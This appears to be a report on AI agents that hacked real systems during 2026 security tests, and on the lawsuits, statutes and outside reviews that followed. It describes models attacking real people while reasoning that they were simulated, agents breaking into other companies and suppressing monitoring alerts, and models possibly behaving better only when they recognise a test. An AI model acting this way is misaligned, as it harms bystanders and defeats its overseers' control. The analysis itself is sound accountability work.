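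AISI acknowledged its own mistakes. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet or warned them against deceiving people. An error in the task prompt had led agents in some runs to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. But it pointed out that in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

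The figures support giving the model a substantial share of the blame. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3 percent). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The comparison is imperfect because the exercise used two simulated networks and only some of the prompts contained the error. Still, if open internet access alone explained the misconduct, it should have been spread more evenly across the models.

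Anthropic's first response emphasised the test. The company said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about evaluating capable agents safely (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

### Two accounts in October

On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and neither blamed the other. AISI (2026) treated security and alignment as separate problems, holding that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) noted that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and that AISI no longer does so. Anthropic then concentrated on its own model and called the model's conduct "a severe form of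 dishonesty".

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's technical report, describes simulated replays of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI reported that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. These results are hard to explain if the model attacked only because it mistook real people for simulated ones.

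Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning includes the claim that it is in a simulation. The advice would also apply to Google's incidents, although the researchers were not writing about them. Evaluators could overcorrect, because a model that attacks a target it has good reason to believe is a practice one is doing what the tester asked. They have to examine whether the model's belief was reasonable and whether it affected what the model did.

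The October accounts differ more over how far the problem extends. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Anthropic's earlier assessment of the Irregular incidents had favoured the training explanation. AISI observed that the newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other developers' models.

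Each organisation's emphasis suits its position. Anthropic sells the newer models and benefits if the worst behaviour belongs mainly to an older one, while AISI exists to find risks across the industry. The evidence does not yet show which is right. A convincing experiment would have to test a model without it being able to tell. The easiest way to do that is to connect the model to real systems, which is how the incidents happened.

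### Which explanation leads to which repair

Anthropic changed its explanation the most. In July, it had called the Irregular incidents mainly operational. At the end of August, it blamed both operational security and the models, and in its later assessment it wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" from the model's statements alone. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and for recklessness in pursuing a task. Companies rarely revise their account of an accident to make their own product look worse. Anthropic also used the findings to support its argument for slowing the development of advanced AI, so the revision was useful to it, but the experiments behind it are detailed enough for others to challenge.

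Irregular, OpenAI and Google have mostly blamed the environment, and none of them had much reason to contest that explanation. It implied that the developers' models were sound. Irregular had to admit a mistake, but a misconfiguration is a limited error that a contractor can fix before returning to work for the same clients. Agreeing spared the firms a public dispute like the one between Delta and CrowdStrike, but it also left none of them with a commercial reason to ask whether the models had behaved badly.

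The test environment was a real cause of the incidents, and it can be fixed quickly. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if Irregular's machines had been offline, and a sealed environment contains a model however it behaves. AISI is now building finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, and the changes Adkins described at Google were to Irregular's procedures. These measures protect bystanders during tests, but they don't protect a business that later has to give the same model internet access for its work.

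Treating the model's choices as a cause leads to repairs to the model itself, which can apply wherever a customer uses it. Anthropic expanded its alignment training and added tests for biased reasoning and recklessness, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Such repairs take longer and are less certain to work. In a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

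One of Anthropic's new rules for evaluators shows why the two kinds of repair depend on each other. Prompts should now state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false. The rule would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often when Anthropic reran its transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. It might have helped less with Mythos 5. In Anthropic's reruns of the PyPI incident, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

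## Lawsuits, statutes and outside investigators after the agent breaches, August to December 2026

After the break-ins of 2026, the AI developers mostly decided for themselves what to repair and what to publish. From August, prosecutors, senators and a small nonprofit tried to dictate those decisions. Much of the law these outsiders could use assumes that a person chose to break into a computer.

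### Intent when no person gave the order

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US computer crime statute, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's computers and took data, but nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI told them to. An AI model cannot be a defendant, and a company's intent ordinarily has to come from the people who work for it. A prosecutor would therefore need to find someone at OpenAI who intended the unauthorised access. No court has yet decided how the intent requirement applies to an intrusion by an AI agent.

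Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, propose using the statute's recklessness provision in *AI Gone Rogue*. The provision covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly damages it. They argue that a company takes a known risk if it removes a capable model's safeguards and has the model exploit software while some connection to the internet remains.

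That describes OpenAI's test fairly well, but recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The provision clearly covers someone who deliberately logs in to a stranger's server and recklessly wipes a disk, but it is much less clear that it covers a company whose agent entered a server nobody there meant to enter.

Cohen and colleagues also rely on two precedents. In 1991, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers and done far more damage than he planned. In 2021, a court let a car owner sue Porsche under the CFAA over a remote software update that had unintended harmful effects. Both cases differ from OpenAI's because the defendants intended the access and misjudged its consequences. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and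 Porsche meant to send its update. OpenAI's staff had chosen a practice target, and it was the agents that chose Hugging Face.

The CFAA also lets victims sue for their losses, but it excludes claims for the negligent design of software. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers a badly built test environment. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found lawmakers and legal experts divided over whether to use the CFAA, the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a new statute, and concluded that existing law may offer no clear answer.

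In June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to prioritize CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers. That wording fits a criminal who uses an agent better than a developer that loses control of one. No federal charges over the breaches are publicly known.

Ballard Spahr advises companies to record each decision to remove a safeguard, including the risks considered and who approved it, because the record can help rebut a charge of recklessness. A risk assessment made before a test can show care, but breach lawyers commonly advise clients not to put investigators' findings in writing, because a report written after a breach usually lists failures. If developers follow Ballard Spahr's advice, later investigators will at least be able to find out who approved each removal.

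### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. If a plaintiff claims that an AI system caused harm, a defendant that developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule covers a developer such as Anthropic, a toolmaker such as Cursor, and a customer such as PocketOS, whose agent deleted the company's database.

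The section removes one defense but does not make anyone liable. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that another person or entity was at fault. In a damages suit over the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could argue that its agents would have failed without the flaws in Hugging Face's software. It could also argue that nobody would have expected the agents to find unknown flaws in JFrog's Artifactory. That second argument would be weak for anything after July 5, when OpenAI's staff learned that agents had taken control of Artifactory.

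Suppose Hugging Face had lost $10 million in staff time and repairs, and a jury put 70 percent of the fault on OpenAI, 10 percent on JFrog and 20 percent on Hugging Face. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses like these, so Hugging Face could collect $8 million from either OpenAI or JFrog, even though JFrog had only 10 percent of the fault. If OpenAI paid, it could then seek $1 million from JFrog, unless their contract prevented it.

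The agents would probably receive no share of the fault, because they are neither persons nor entities. In some states, victims of an ordinary breach cannot collect the share of damages a jury assigns to an intruder who has no money. With an AI agent, all of the fault has to go to parties that can be sued. Courts might have reached this result without the new section, since a machine has never been able to pay damages, but with it, plaintiffs don't have to argue the point.

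Section 1714.46 may not help a plaintiff prove intent. If OpenAI says that none of its employees knew about the intrusion, it is denying something the plaintiff must prove in a computer crime claim. That is different from saying that OpenAI is excused because the agents acted alone, although in practice the same evidence would support both. A court will have to decide whether the section bars the denial as well as the excuse.

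### A nonprofit asks for an injunction

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, seeking a court order but no damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

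LASST's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. The wording about causing access fits an AI agent better than the federal statute does. Only the owner or lessee of a computer can sue directly under the California law, so LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice because it violates another law.

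To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to an Aetna policy. OpenAI can reply that LASST exists to work on such dangers and chose to spend its money this way. If such spending is enough to allow a suit, almost any advocacy group could sue over almost any AI incident.

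Knowledge is the harder element to prove. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). US courts generally find wilful blindness when someone believes that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. LASST's best evidence comes from OpenAI's own report. Staff let a test continue after an alert on June 27, and resumed testing two days after finding that agents had seized a shared system. This is strong evidence of carelessness and perhaps of recklessness, but much weaker evidence that anyone suspected an attack on another company and chose not to look.

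The order LASST wants has a similar weakness, because it would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack while it was happening, so it might have complied with such an order. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Lotz he hoped an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. An order that required isolated test networks, or a halt after an unexplained alert, would do more to achieve this.

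LASST also calls it unfair for OpenAI to impose the costs of its decisions on others. Lotz connects this to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to "[m]ake cyber defense an immediate leadership priority". The advice is sensible, since criminals will use AI models too. But if the danger comes from a developer's own tests, one company can contain its agents far more cheaply than thousands of companies can defend against them.

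OpenAI called the breach a serious incident and the suit "completely without merit".

### California's suit and the 80 incidents

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a broader case in the same court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees. Bonta rejects talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies". He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

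One of Bonta's two legal claims is under the Unfair Competition Law. He alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while failing to follow its own policies. This claim depends on what OpenAI said and did, so Bonta does not have to prove that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face. The part of the case against SolarWinds that survived longest similarly compared the company's specific statements about security with its internal practices.

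Bonta also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. California courts have applied this doctrine more broadly than most. In 2017, an appeals court held three former makers of lead paint jointly and severally liable for a nuisance in people's homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But those companies had promoted the paint for decades, and it was still on the walls. Bonta has to show that OpenAI's tests are a continuing danger to anyone with a computer connected to the internet, although OpenAI has since stopped some of the tests and changed others.

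The most important new information is Bonta's statement that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. On those figures, the public knew of at most about a third.

A loss of control could mean anything from an agent reaching a forbidden website to a break-in at another company. OpenAI may have published only the cases it considered serious, so the gap does not prove that it hid the worst ones. But outsiders cannot check this without a description of each incident, and Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them. He says it answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external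 communications. His office served an investigative subpoena on September 30, and within seven weeks the inquiry had produced a total that OpenAI had not published.

OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the leading AI developers had found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The company pointed to its technical report, the independent review it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations, and its new safeguards and disclosure framework.

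OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out is partly fair. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into real systems, and Google kept its case from the public for weeks. But only OpenAI is known to have had about 700 agents join an attack after its staff had missed several warnings, and other companies' failures would not excuse a false statement by OpenAI. Its list of improvements mostly doesn't address Bonta's claims, which concern what OpenAI did and promised before the attack and what it withheld from him afterwards.

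OpenAI has a better argument about incentives. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, as well as research it published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Other developers will notice that a prosecutor used voluntary findings as evidence, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission used a security chief's blunt slides against SolarWinds. They will also notice that he separately accused OpenAI of withholding information. A developer that publishes little may give prosecutors less to quote, but it will have more to explain when it is subpoenaed.

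Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it repay those who lost money and give up profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The two defendants would together owe $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack. Even the larger sum would matter less to OpenAI than a court order controlling how it tests models. No ruling on the substance of either suit had been reported by early December 2026.

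### Why Hugging Face and the suppliers are absent

Hugging Face is not a party to either case, although it could have brought the simplest one. Because it owned the computers, it could sue under California's computer crime law without having to show indirect harm. Instead, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for complete records and $100 million worth of computing power. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) describes his response as treating the breach as a problem for the entire field. The day after he made his demands public, the chipmaker Nvidia announced an alliance to develop AI security that included Hugging Face but not OpenAI.

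Hugging Face also had little to gain from suing. The agents reached only five customer datasets, and a damages suit would have let OpenAI's lawyers question Hugging Face's engineers about the flaws in its own software. ABC13 Houston's *Nvidia is buying AI startup that was hacked by OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, in a deal announced on September 3. OpenAI is a large buyer of Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia has little reason to inherit a lawsuit against it. The purchase can't explain Delangue's choice in July, but it makes a later suit less likely. Hugging Face has at least two years from the breach to bring one.

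JFrog, Modal and the evaluation contractor Irregular are absent for a different reason. LASST and Bonta mainly want to change OpenAI's conduct, whereas plaintiffs in the MOVEit and Snowflake cases wanted compensation and sued suppliers and customers together because they did not know which firm would have to pay it. JFrog did not promise the public that OpenAI's agents were under control, and an order against JFrog would not contain them. Adding JFrog as a defendant would also help OpenAI present the breach as the combined result of several firms' mistakes.

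Because the complaint doesn't seek damages, there is no loss to split into percentages, and OpenAI has little to recover through contribution. Most of the dispute between firms therefore stays out of court, though OpenAI can still use the suppliers' flaws to argue about causation. The complaint also lists "Does 1-100", placeholders California plaintiffs use for defendants they may identify later, so Bonta could add another company.

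### The other states, the Senate and the FTC

The earliest official demands came from states with much less direct authority over a San Francisco company. On August 3, 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, sent a letter telling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve the company's records (Office of the Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They listed 11 categories, including any notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves and any staff complaints about safeguards, and warned that a court could punish OpenAI if it lost such material. The demand to preserve records was probably the most useful one in the letter, because routine deletion can destroy evidence.

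The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop testing its models' hacking abilities until it could show that it did so responsibly. OpenAI had already blocked the test involved and stopped using the model that led the attack. A longer halt would have a drawback, because developers need such tests to learn what a model can do before releasing it. The letter relied on press reports and repeated the early belief that the agents' aim was to steal the test's answers, which outside researchers corrected three weeks later.

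On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena and an inquiry into whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer protection laws. In September, Florida, which was already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, asked a court to temporarily stop the company from developing its technology further.

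A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify, just as Amazon had declined to attend the SolarWinds hearing. Hawley wanted developers to be liable on the principle that "if you break it, you pay for it". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm thought existing laws might already offer some ways to hold companies responsible, and that senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would hand the lead to China. Hawley's principle works well if one company built the agent, ran it and failed to contain it. It doesn't settle who should pay in the PocketOS case, where the customer, the toolmaker, the model's developer and the cloud host could each blame another for breaking the database.

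The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, took a similar position. He warned companies that human operators, not the tools, are accountable for "rogue" AI (Bolt, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, 2026). Two days later, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). It declined to say more. In 2019, two senators had asked the FTC to investigate Amazon, apparently without any public result.

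Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts Ferguson's warning with his dissent two years earlier, as a commissioner, from a penalty against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Ferguson argued then that the FTC needed proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid, and that punishing the maker of a general tool for what others might do with it would discourage innovation. The two positions can be reconciled, because Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, while OpenAI ran its own agents. The injury requirement is a bigger obstacle now, because a breach that reached five datasets harmed few consumers. The FTC may find it easier to prove that a company made misleading promises.

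### Who must report, and who must pay

Lawsuits assign responsibility after an incident, but several newer laws set specific duties in advance. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting limit and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by the news site The Paypers. The developer must report an incident no matter who caused it, so it cannot wait for a contractor such as Irregular to accept blame.

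The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, and OpenAI could plausibly argue that most of its 80 incidents fell outside both categories. A report would not have reached the public promptly either, because California keeps the reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries. The law would have given other companies little of what they learned from Hugging Face's voluntary account.

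The European Union has concentrated on who pays. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. If several firms are liable for the same damage, the person can collect full compensation from any of them, and the firms then divide the cost among themselves under national law. A firm cannot use its contract terms to escape liability to the injured person, or reduce what it owes because an intruder exploited the defect.

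Suppose an AI assistant deletes a German family's photos because its maker gave it too much access and the undo function in a supplier's storage software was faulty. The family can claim from either company without knowing which mistake mattered more. This solves the problem Jon Woodard, a Californian, faced when he sued OpenAI and Mixpanel and each raised a different objection.

The directive would not have helped the companies in the 2026 incidents, including PocketOS and Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim and the loss of data used for professional purposes is not covered. OpenAI's experimental model was also not on the market.

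A second proposal, the European Commission's AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have helped businesses bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Businesses harmed by another company's agent in Europe must therefore rely on their contracts and on national rules, which vary by country.

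### Insurers and the agent's mistakes

Insurance can shift a loss away from the firm that is legally liable. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would normally count as an ordinary intrusion under the victim's cyber policy, and the insurer that paid could then try to recover the money from the developer. A policy that covers only unauthorised access might not apply to a deletion like the one at PocketOS, because the agent used a valid credential on its owner's behalf.

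Insurers have also begun to limit their exposure. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI became available in the standard general liability wording that many US insurers use. Insurers can absorb one very large loss more easily than thousands of smaller losses with the same cause. A widely used model could cause such losses by making the same mistake for thousands of customers.

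Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures, and some require tests or controls first. This could make insurers useful enforcers, because a company would pay a higher premium if its agent had access to its live database and backups. But insurers need to know which controls prevent losses, and they have few claims to learn from in such a new market. Where a policy excludes AI failures, the deployer bears the loss unless a supplier was at fault and its liability cap is high enough to cover a meaningful share.

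Bonta's suit is unusual because, if he wins, OpenAI will have to pay any penalties and restitution itself. California forbids insurers from paying them in an Unfair Competition Law case that the attorney general brings. SolarWinds, by contrast, expected its insurers to cover its $26 million settlement with shareholders.

### Investigators inside the companies

Courts may take years to obtain information that a company's employees can look up in an afternoon. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of the nonprofit METR access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR had earlier taken part in the short review of the Hugging Face breach.

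| Arrangement | Outsiders | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's review of the breach, August | Three researchers working with METR and Redwood Research | Could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Anthropic's resident evaluators, October | Six METR staff | Cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

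Anthropic's terms look the most generous. Much of what happens inside an AI developer is confidential, and the word "narrow" limits what the company can remove. But these terms apply only to METR, and Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, and a narrow scope was the main weakness of the August review.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot end an inspection it dislikes, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR can publish its findings, but bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential. That confidentiality is why Capital One could try to withhold thousands of documents about its dealings with its supervisors.

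METR has shown that it will publish criticism. On October 20, it released a review of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version. Readers have reason to trust that monitoring less, but without the examples, other developers can't use the review to look for the same weakness in their own.

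A separate risk comes from relying on so few organisations. METR now works inside two competing developers and needs continued access to both. The researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face breach admitted that they made some of their edits partly because they worried about discouraging future invitations. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legal duty would make it harder for a developer to end outside review after a harsh report, though the developer could still choose a milder auditor.

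### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) covers both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

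The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Neither side has published the messages, so outsiders cannot tell what information passed to METR or whether anyone had approved it. Developers need rules about such sharing, because an employee who sends out details of an unreleased model could expose attack methods or customers' data, even with good intentions. But if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI punished a researcher for how they did an assigned task, and whatever its motive, colleagues who deal with evaluators will reasonably say less until they know exactly what they may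 share.

The 15 attorneys general had told OpenAI in August not to punish protected whistleblowing, but the law may not protect this kind of conversation. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to investigate, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. About five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, which should give its remaining staff an approved way to speak to METR about matters within the agreed scope.
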